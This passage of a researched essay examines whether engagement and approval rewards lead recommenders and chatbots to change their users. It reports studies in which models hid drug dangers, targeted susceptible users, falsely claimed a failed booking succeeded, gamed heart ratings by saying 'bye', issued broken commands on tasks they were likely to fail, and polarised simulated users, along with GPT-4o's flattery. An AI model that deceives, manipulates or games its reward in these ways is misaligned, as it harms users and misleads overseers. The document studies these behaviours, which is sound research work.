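This outer loop has less direct control than population-based training, because it selects designs and trains each one instead of copying the weights of whichever model did best. But it can run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for human engineers. *RecHarness* (2026) describes several similar systems elsewhere. YouTube chose the long horizon because it wants satisfied viewers and not just clicks. The reported results don't show whether the winning versions served viewers better or changed what they wanted.

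The design of an A/B test affects how much it can reward a version for changing its users. If a company assigns each user to one version for a month, any change that version causes in its users counts toward its score. If the company instead picks a version at random on each visit, users changed by one version spend most of their later visits with the others, so those visits count toward the others' scores, much as in context swapping. But random assignment by visit also makes slow harm harder to detect, and detecting slow harm is one of the best reasons to run a long test.

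Selecting models by user approval has already contributed to the release of a bad one. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training for the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in A/B tests seemed to like it, and the company launched it, then began withdrawing it within days. According to a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The model probably didn't need to change anyone to do well in these tests, since many people already like agreement. But a longer test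 that used the same ratings might also have favoured a model that made people want more agreement.

### Repeated retraining

A company may also retrain a model on what people did with the last version. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can amount to reinforcement learning even if nobody writes down a reward. Suppose users keep some of a model's outputs and discard the rest, and the company trains the next version to imitate the kept ones. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, would push the model in the same direction if each kept output received a reward of 1 and each discarded one received 0, because outputs with zero reward drop out of its calculation. In the experiments, a program kept only correct solutions to planning puzzles, and after five generations the model solved more than twice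 as many puzzles as the original in each of three domains.

The paper raises the concern that nobody controls this implicit reward when the public does the filtering. But the proof does not show that a model will learn to change people for the benefit of its successors. Each output gets credit only for being kept, not for making later outputs more likely to be kept, so retraining alone is closer to the inner loop that passed the tests. Retraining could still favour such changes through correlation. If a flattering model makes its users fonder of flattery, the next round of data will contain more flattery that people kept, and training will reinforce it.

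### Language models trained on users' reactions

A model can learn to change a person without an outer loop if the change raises its reward soon enough. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models in rounds on the reactions of simulated users, in conversations of one or two turns. In one setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a drug. Those who went ahead enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to leave out the dangers and encourage users to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting was unrealistic, but it extends the earlier result by showing that ordinary training can reveal an incentive to change the user when the benefit arrives within the same conversation. In longer conversations,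 more changes in a person can raise the model's reward before the conversation ends.

Models also learned to tell users apart. When only 2% of a simulated therapy chatbot's users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and behave properly with the rest. Averaging results over all users could easily hide this.

Training on real users has so far produced clearer evidence of models exploiting the measure they are rewarded on than of models changing people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's Llama partly on a prediction of whether users would mark a reply with a heart. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts. It also used the word "bye" in 2.8%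 of its replies, up from 0.72%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often give a heart as they say goodbye, so the model had learned to end conversations, sometimes when the user showed no sign of wanting to leave.

Han and colleagues also suggest using the predicted number of hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to decide which versions to release. Across ten earlier versions, the prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Choosing releases this way would be another outer loop, though a fairly short-sighted one as long as the predictor stays fixed. If the company kept retraining the predictor on its current users, the predictor would increasingly reflect people whom earlier versions had influenced.

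The coding company Cursor retrains its model Composer on users' responses as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the company was discarding those examples instead of penalising them. It also learned to ask questions to avoid making risky edits. The team fixed both problems and argues that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. That seems right for broken code, but it is less reassuring about gradual changes in the users themselves, such as growing dependence on the model, because people who have changed this way may not complain.

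A judge that stays fixed during training offers some protection, because the learner cannot alter it. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) retrained small language models every night on their own attempts at simulated tasks, for up to a year. In some versions, a separate, fixed model read the user's reactions and decided which attempts to learn from. But when the simulated customers could not see whether the task had succeeded, 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customers had thanked the model, even though the judge had read their reactions correctly. For the same reason, such a judge would accept worse work from a model that taught real customers to be satisfied with less.

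## Does rewarding engagement lead systems to change their users?

People who worry about engagement rewards often conflate three claims: that these rewards give a system an incentive to change its users, that systems learn to act on this incentive, and that the recommenders and chatbots in daily use have already done so. Causal reasoning is enough to support the first claim, and simulated recommenders have learned to act on the incentive. Experiments on real products show that a feed can shift some opinions slightly, but they don't show that any recommender learned to shift them because it brings more clicks.

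### Where the incentive comes from

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) use *user tampering* to mean that a recommender manipulates people's opinions to get more engagement from them later. They begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform and clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice likes politics, while Bob clicked because some of his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has the same record for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. A model of the situation therefore has to include each person's actual interests, which are missing from the record.

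Once the model includes people's interests, a recommendation can earn a click now or, by changing those interests, more clicks later. The recommender has an incentive to change someone's interests if it can influence them, if some interests bring more clicks than others, and if its reward counts the later clicks. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why some interests might bring more clicks. A site may have more material on some subjects, and a strong taste for one thing may produce more engagement than a mild liking for many. These conditions are easy to meet, so the incentive probably exists for most recommenders with a long horizon, though it could be very weak.

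Kasirzadeh and Evans also define what it means to act on the incentive. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on anyone's interests. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation, where they can switch the effect off, but not with real people.

The definition also covers some recommenders that are rewarded only for the next click, and so gain nothing from changing people. Suppose a user slightly prefers cooking videos to football, but becomes keener on football with each match they watch. Such a recommender would learn to offer football to people who have just watched some. If watching didn't change people, it would have kept offering cooking, so it counts as exploiting its users.

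### A recommender that polarises its users

In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, a recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It receives a reward of 1 for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing post and 0.1 for each of the other two kinds. The other simulated users are a moderate left-wing user, a centrist, and two right-wing users who mirror those on the left. The recommender has data only on the posts it has shown and the user's clicks.

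The researchers gave the system one way to change users. When left-wing users see a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts rises by a random factor, to a maximum of 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing posts, which they were more likely to click on. Right-wing users got the reverse. The centrist, whom the simulation did not allow to change, got centrist posts. The recommender behaved in much the same way with new users who had other starting probabilities.

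A rough calculation shows why this increases clicks. Suppose each opposing post raises the probability of a click on the user's own side by 10%. If the recommender shows a strong left user only left-wing posts, it gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. If it starts with seven right-wing posts, it gets only 0.7 clicks from those, but the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts reaches the maximum of 0.75. The remaining 23 posts then bring 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18. The gain almost disappears in a session of only ten posts, where the best plan starts with two right-wing posts and gets 4.07 clicks instead of 4.

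A much simpler policy got about as much reward as the trained one. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session, then used only the one that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training runs produced the manipulative policy even though a less manipulative one got about as much reward. But the simple policy also benefits from polarisation, since about three of its ten random posts come from the opposing side. A fairer comparison would be with a policy trained on users who can't change.

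The result also depends on how the researchers modelled the users. The polarising effect has some support, since research led by the sociologist Christopher Bail found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. But the simulated users never calm down or change sides, and they never leave, however many unwelcome posts they see. A real platform would risk losing people during the second quarter of the session. The simulation shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can find such a strategy without anyone describing it, if it increases engagement. It can't show whether the strategy would increase engagement among real people.

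### Tastes that follow the supply

Carroll and colleagues simulated a gentler kind of influence. They represented each user's taste and each video as a direction, like a compass bearing, and users value a video more the closer its direction is to their own. At each step, the user sees a selection of videos, picks one they are likely to enjoy, and then adjusts their taste. This adjustment follows an economic theory in which people drift toward tastes that are convenient given what they expect to be offered, while keeping some attachment to their current tastes.

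All the users started with tastes around 130°. The researchers made users choose more consistently when their tastes were near 80° or 270°, which made them easier to satisfy. A recommender trained with a long horizon moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. A recommender with a short horizon also moved them, but much less.

### Estimating a shift before it happens

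Carroll and colleagues want companies to predict such shifts before they release a recommender. This is difficult because a company's logs record what users chose, which depends on the options they were shown as well as on their tastes. Picking a cooking video reveals much more about someone's tastes when the rest of the page is about politics than when every video on it is about cooking.

Their method therefore assumes a rule for how people with a given taste choose from a given selection. A neural network estimates a user's current taste from their history, and the rule turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until the predictions match the choices in the logs. To test a new recommender, the researchers use it to make a selection for a simulated user. They then draw the user's choice from the prediction, add it to the history, and repeat. This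 forecasts how tastes would develop under a recommender that nobody has yet used.

The researchers trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. It estimated tastes almost as well as a method that used the true rule for how tastes changed, and it still did well when given a somewhat wrong rule for how people choose. The researchers expect real people to be harder to model, because people's tastes also depend on their beliefs about the world.

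### Safe shifts

We can't tell from a forecast alone which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues address this indirectly by naming a few developments that they trust not to be particularly harmful, which they call *safe shifts*, and treating large departures from these as suspect. One safe shift is for the user's initial taste to stay the same. Another, the "natural" shift, is the way the user's taste would have developed with a recommender that chose at random, which stands in for having no recommender.

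They measure a departure by taking how much the user, as shaped by the recommender, values the things they chose, and subtracting how much the same user would have valued those things under the safe shift. If someone now values a chosen video at 0.9, but would have valued it at 0.1 with their original taste and 0.2 after a natural shift, the departures are 0.8 from the original taste and 0.7 from the natural shift.

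The penalised recommender's reward is the sum of all three values, with equal weights. If v is the value to the current user, v₀ the value by the original taste and vₙ the value by the natural one, then

v + v₀ + vₙ = 3v − (v − v₀) − (v − vₙ).

The reward is therefore three times the engagement, minus the two departures. It is 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.2 for the video in the example and 1.8 for a video that the user would value at 0.6 in all three cases.

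The table shows the total value of what users chose, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Recommender | By current taste (engagement) | By original taste | By natural taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its users ended up choosing things they would originally have found worthless. With the penalty, their choices were worth far more by both of the other standards. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of almost 30% that few companies would consider small. The recommender with the penalty got only about 8% less engagement than the short-sighted one.

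These figures come from the true rule for how tastes change, which a real company wouldn't have. When the researchers used the neural network's estimates instead, the recommenders ranked in the same order, but the manipulative one's score by natural taste rose from −1.09 to 2.05, making it look much safer than it was. A company that used the method to compare two recommenders would still have chosen correctly, but a company that released any recommender with a positive score would have released the manipulative one.

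The random recommender is also an awkward standard, because it still influences people. Its recommendations depend on what the site stocks, so on a site full of conspiracy videos, a growing interest in conspiracies could count as natural. Because the list of safe shifts is short, the penalty discourages harmless changes too, such as a recommender introducing someone to opera.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. Other assumptions about users could weaken that incentive. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who can respond to a drift in their opinions by clicking less. If they keep cutting back, their opinions return to where they started, but they eventually leave the platform. They can also cut back just enough to keep the drift within a limit they accept.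 A recommender that pushed these users too far would lose clicks. This protects only people who notice that they are changing and mind it.

### What field experiments have found

Researchers can test whether recommenders change real people by randomly assigning users to different feeds. Academics working with Meta did this on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. According to the summary in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), restoring a chronological feed, limiting reshared posts and showing less from like-minded sources all had no detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

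YouTube has a reputation for radicalising people. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of its interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people, using videos about gun control and the minimum wage. In three experiments, some people got recommendations split evenly between the two sides, and others got three out of four from the side of the video they had just watched. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but had no substantial effect on their attitudes. In the fourth, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, with similarly little effect on their attitudes. People watched for only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on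 small, vulnerable groups.

In a much longer test, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Five alternative rankings favoured posts that might reduce hostility between the parties or inform people better. On average, these reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This is small, but the gap has grown by an average of only 0.6 points a year in recent decades. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence. The study tested ten main outcomes, so a result that only just passes the usual threshold for significance needs some caution. The reduction in the warmth gap does agree with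 an earlier ten-day experiment on X, which found a reduction of 2.1 points. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, that experiment, with 1,256 users, also found that hostility rose when the researchers made hostile posts more prominent.

The alternative rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. These results do not fit the idea that a platform must divide people to keep them using it.

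The clearest evidence that a company's own algorithm has changed opinions also comes from X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in summer 2023. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on a combined index of views on policy and current events (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalties and hostility toward the other party did not change.

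Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appear in a chronological feed. This may also explain the Meta results, since an experiment that removes an algorithm years later will find no effect if the algorithm changed people when they first used it. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the rest in ways that the researchers could not measure.

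Even this experiment doesn't show that the algorithm had learned to change people. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, so the algorithm may have been promoting popular posts and shifted users' politics as a by-product. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may also depend on what the platform's owner wants. Neither explanation requires people with changed opinions to be more profitable. Showing that X's system acted on an incentive to change its users would require evidence that it ranked certain posts higher because people clicked more in the weeks after seeing them.

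### Slow changes and changes of one's own

A short experiment can miss a slow change. Suppose a feed moves opinions by 0.01 standard deviations a week. After seven weeks the total is 0.07, which an experiment the size of the one on X usually couldn't distinguish from chance. If the drift continued at the same rate for two years, the total would be more than a full standard deviation. Measuring only the average can also obscure large effects on a few users. If a feed moves 2% of its users by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest, the average moves by only 0.02.

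Experiments on individuals also leave out some effects of changing a whole platform. If everyone had a less hostile feed, people might write less hostile posts, which their friends would then see. For this reason, Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would work better if a platform adopted them.

Researchers who rely on a platform's logs instead of a randomised experiment can make the opposite mistake and blame the recommender for changes that people made for their own reasons. A woman who becomes pregnant will start watching videos about babies, and the recommender will soon offer more of them, so her history will look as if the recommender had drawn her in. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) separated the two by comparing bots that copied real users' viewing with bots that started from those users'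 histories and then followed YouTube's recommendations. The bots that followed the recommendations saw less partisan material on average, especially when the user had watched a lot of it. When a bot switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos. Most of the partisan viewing therefore seemed to reflect what the users wanted.

Audits that use bots measure what a recommender supplies, but they can't establish where users' preferences came from, because bots have no opinions to change. The same limit applies to newer methods, such as that of *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), which compares what the same account sees in X's algorithmic and chronological feeds.

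A recommender can also raise engagement for a long time by discovering a taste that people already had. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a large short-video platform's campaign to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for several weeks afterward.

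Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect their interest in them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender kept offering celebrity content afterwards. If they are right, the campaign changed the feed much more than it changed viewers' tastes. It is hard to rule out that a week of celebrity videos also made some people fonder of celebrities, since in both cases people click more and the recommender responds.

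### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot has more ways to influence a person than a feed does, because it can write something new for each user. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. Nobody programmed the model to pick out susceptible people, but it learned to because this earned the most approval. Encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, and encouraging nobody would have lost that of the 2%. The users' descriptions contained clues, such as a tendency to depend on the chatbot, and the model still learned to target the susceptible users when the clues did not mention gullibility.

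Testers can also easily miss a small minority of susceptible users. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them. On public tests for flattery and toxic language, the model that targeted the 2% scored no worse than it had before training.

The researchers tried two safeguards. One was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. Even when this made up three quarters of the total, the harmful behaviour declined very little. The models did do better on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

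The other safeguard was a second model that filtered out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly the best, and in one task filtering led to subtler manipulation. In that task, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user did not see the error. When trained only on user approval, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it mostly stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, such as by raising doubts about the weather. The filter removes only what it recognises as harmful, so the model can still earn approval through manipulation that the filter misses.

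These models more often exploited weaknesses the simulated users already had than changed the users. Williams and colleagues also tried rewarding the models over up to ten steps, where changing a user should earn more reward. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, but the training was unstable, so the result may reflect the training method more than the incentive. The researchers expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon training methods improve.

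### The GPT-4o update

A real-world case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The update combined several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

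Adding a reward based on user ratings can lead training to encourage flattery even if the original reward still penalizes it. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the original reward and 1.0 higher on user ratings. If the original reward has 90% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, flattery changes the total by −0.27 + 0.10 = −0.17, and training discourages it. If the original reward's weight falls to 70%, the change is −0.21 + 0.30 = +0.09, and training encourages it.

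OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for flattery. The company finished rolling out the update on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday. The episode is good evidence that a reward for approval can push a widely used product toward flattery. It is much weaker evidence of lasting effects on people, because the version was in general use for only a few days and OpenAI's account includes no measurement of whether users changed.

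### Does a longer measure remove the incentive?

After the withdrawal, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". There is a reasonable case for this, because flattery pleases people immediately, while the consequences of bad advice take time to appear. Someone who quit a job on a chatbot's encouragement may rate the chatbot lower a month later. Return visits appeal to companies as a measure for a similar reason, since people tend to stop using a product that keeps letting them down. A longer-term measure can also avoid rewarding tricks that work only on a particular signal. The Llama model that learned to say "bye" to collect hearts would have gained nothing by doing so if it had been rewarded for users coming back.

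But measuring over a longer period also rewards changes in the user that take time to raise the score. Suppose a company compares three chatbots by how satisfied the same users are on the first day and three months later, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Chatbot | First day | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Gives honest, useful advice | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Flatters users, who grow tired of it | 0.85 | 0.50 |
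| Gradually makes users rely on its reassurance | 0.75 | 0.90 |

A company that looks only at first-day engagement will choose the flattering chatbot. One that waits three months will avoid that mistake but choose the chatbot that makes people dependent. Neither measure distinguishes that chatbot from one that people have good reason to like. The longer measure removes the incentive for influence that wears off or that people come to regret, but it strengthens the incentive for influence that lasts and leaves them content. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, too, the recommender that counted later engagement changed its users more than the one that counted only immediate engagement.

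How much this matters depends on how the company uses the measure. If the company only uses it to choose between a few finished versions of a system, a version that makes people dependent can arise only by chance or as a side effect of something else. If the company trains the system on the measure, any reply that makes a later visit more likely can be rewarded, which can directly push the system toward such replies.

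Rewarding satisfaction and rewarding return visits also create different incentives. A chatbot that teaches someone to write their own job applications may leave them very satisfied but with less reason to come back. This would count as a failure if the reward were based on return visits, but could count as a success if it were based on a survey three months later that included people who had stopped using the product.

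The sleep campaign shows that even a long-term measure of use can be misleading. The campaign was meant to get people to put down their phones, but it raised return visits and time spent for weeks. A company that rewarded either would have had good reason to repeat it.

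## Who decides whether a change in a person is an improvement?

Even if a company could measure everything about its users without error and knew which changes its system had caused, it wouldn't know which changes to reward, because people may judge a change differently before and after it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A perfect record of her preferences would show that they conflict, but not which one the assistant should follow.

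The problem is worse if the assistant can affect what Alice wants. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then eat badly and feel satisfied, which would have horrified her when she made the first request.

### A model in which the judge can change

Reinforcement learning normally assumes one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let it vary with the person, and call the result a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. It has five parts:

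- S, the possible states of the world outside the person
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person, each written θ
- A, the actions the system can take
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- Rθ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in state θ would assign to that step

An action can therefore change the person as well as the world, and different versions of the person can rate the same step differently. Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist, has these ratings for a single step:

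| | AI does nothing | AI shows a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

By Bob's present ratings, the AI should never show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to love them, but by his altered ratings it should always show them. Carroll and colleagues call this case *normatively ambiguous* because no policy is best by the ratings of every version of him. The designer has to choose a rule for scoring the whole course of events as a single number, and that rule determines which version's ratings count.

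If Bob's rating at the time sets the reward for each step, one push gives a total reward of −100, compared with 10 for doing nothing. Two pushes give −100 + 100 = 0, compared with 20. Three give 100, compared with 30, so influencing Bob gives more reward than doing nothing from the third step on.

If the conversion is bad enough, Bob could rate the first push low enough to outweigh everything that follows, but the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings in reply, and so on without end. Adding up the ratings also assumes that a point means the same to both versions, which can produce odd results. Suppose a man rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced he rates them at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer inaction. Yet over three steps, two pushes followed by inaction score 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, while leaving him alone scores 15.

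### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, and the table shows how each applies to Bob and two other examples. Derek wants to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. An AI could motivate him to, but he would dislike the life once he had it. In the clickbait example, a misleading headline briefly pleases a user but damages their trust in later recommendations. Where several policies are equally good under a rule, the table shows the least desirable one.

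| Rule | Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Encourage | Show |
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Convert | Leave alone | Show only at the last step |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Leave alone | Encourage | Show |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Convert | Encourage until the last step | Avoid |
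| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Leave alone | Encourage | Show |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the system does not alter their development | Leave alone | Leave alone | Avoid |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version | Leave alone | Leave alone | Avoid |

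Using the initial ratings seems to give the system no reason to change the person. This protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one and bring him back if he drifts away. Updating the ratings from time to time may not help, because Bob may repeat that he wants to stay as he is. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticizes assistants that treat a user's current preferences as a fixed target, since users and societies both change.

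Derek's case shows that honouring someone's initial wishes can also change that person. At first, Derek values being a poet even if it won't make him happy, so the AI encourages him. He becomes someone who rates each further step of that life at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his new ratings don't count. The AI isn't explicitly rewarded for changing Derek, but it can't give him what he asked for without doing so.

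Using the final ratings gives the system the most freedom to influence people, although these ratings have the advantage of hindsight and people often do refine their judgements over time. The system earns a higher score by converting Bob even if there is only one step, because he becomes a conspiracy theorist who rates that step at 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive when developers train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, since an answer can score well by persuading the person who reads it.

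Two of the rules refer to the *inaction policy*, under which the system does nothing and the person develops without it. The natural shifts reward averages over the views that the person would probably have held at each step under that policy, an idea related to the safe shifts proposed for recommenders. This lets people grow, but only in ways they would have grown anyway. It also gives the wrong result for Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet. The constrained rule forbids the system from changing the person's development at all, which rules out influence by definition, along with much of what a therapy chatbot is for.

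A designer who is confident that one view is right can privilege it. One well-known proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, is to use what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint of this kind. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach or reliably infer such an ideal state of mind. Acting on a privileged view may also turn the person into someone who rejects it, as with Derek's initial view.

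A designer can't choose a rule from the ratings alone. Bob's ratings also fit a coach and a reluctant runner, so any rule that uses only the ratings must allow both kinds of influence or neither. A critic could reply that the model should include whatever distinguishes the cases. Carroll and colleagues agree that this would help in principle, but doubt that designers could find out everything relevant from the people concerned.

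### How far ahead the system looks

The real-time rule is the closest to how recommenders learn from clicks. It is intuitively appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. A shorter horizon looks like a simple fix for cases like Bob's.

Carroll and colleagues find that a short horizon prevents some kinds of influence but not others. A longer horizon makes more influence possible, because a system can't learn a ten-step strategy if it trains on episodes of five steps. It can also make influence more worthwhile by leaving more time to make up the reward lost at first. They prove this second effect for cases with two versions of a person, where the result of each action is certain and the change is permanent. If the average reward per step can be higher after the change than without it, influence is the best policy at every sufficiently long horizon. The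 initial loss only affects how long the horizon must be. If a change loses 10,000 points at first and then earns one extra point per step, it makes up the loss after 10,000 steps.

A system that optimizes over a short horizon can miss the costs of influencing people. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will show clickbait, while one with a longer horizon will avoid it until the last step, when there is no future trust to lose. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also reward encouraging addictive viewing, which a short-horizon system may not discover because it takes too long to develop.

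Influence can also be the better policy only at medium horizons. In another of their examples, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7, falling by one each step after that. Influence yields more total reward only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore introduce an incentive to influence the person, and so would shortening it from 20 to 10.

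It is also hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. A recommender may choose each video separately, picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that if the company keeps retraining the predictions on the results, the recommender approaches the policy that maximizes viewing time over a long horizon. Their argument requires accurate predictions and users whose responses follow stable patterns, and real services may not meet either condition.

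### Requiring every version to agree

ParetoUD, the last of the eight rules, allows a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction. If Vθ(π) is the total reward expected from policy π, as rated by version θ, the test is

Vθ(π) ≥ Vθ(inaction) for every θ in Θ.

If several policies pass, the system must choose one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another.

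The test permits some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor thinks staying undecided is the worst outcome. The test therefore allows the AI to persuade Taylor to take up either career, but it doesn't determine which.

In Bob's case, any policy that includes a push fails the test, because by his present ratings each push replaces a 10 with a −100. The reluctant runner has the same ratings, so the coach must stay silent too. Inaction always passes because the test compares it with itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that the test would often recommend inaction in real situations, and that designers need a further way to evaluate changes in preferences. Carroll and colleagues also consider the test too conservative for many purposes, but suggest that if no action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system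 at all.

The test is especially strict because Θ includes every version of the person that any policy could produce. If an exercise app could turn Alice into someone who hates exercise, that version of her can veto the app's help, even if the app would never change her that way. Excluding versions that only manipulation could produce would make the test more useful, but the designer would first have to decide what counts as manipulation.

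Philosophers have had a similar argument about nudges, which institutions use to steer people's choices. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges themselves better off afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objected that the nudge might have manipulated that judgement, and suggested that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues note that their test extends Pettigrew's idea to policies with many steps.

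### Reasons that change with the person

Derek's example is adapted from a case that the philosopher Derek Parfit describes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit recalls that from age 7 to 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this even if the desire later faded. It did fade, though he never came to think less of poetry. He expects that most people would find it hard to believe that the old desire gives him a strong reason to write poems now. If they are right, this counts against an AI that keeps pushing Derek after he has stopped wanting to be a poet, but not against one that helps him while he still wants it. The philosopher Steven Luper doubts Parfit's case for ignoring desires that people no longer care about, according to the abstract of *Past Desires and the Dead*.

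Parfit thinks it matters how a desire was lost. Some desires, such as wanting to swim tonight if one still feels like it, apply only as long as they last. Others disappear because a person changes their mind about what is worth wanting. It is then usually rational to ignore the old desire, unless the person regards the change as a corruption, in which case their earlier values deserve more weight.

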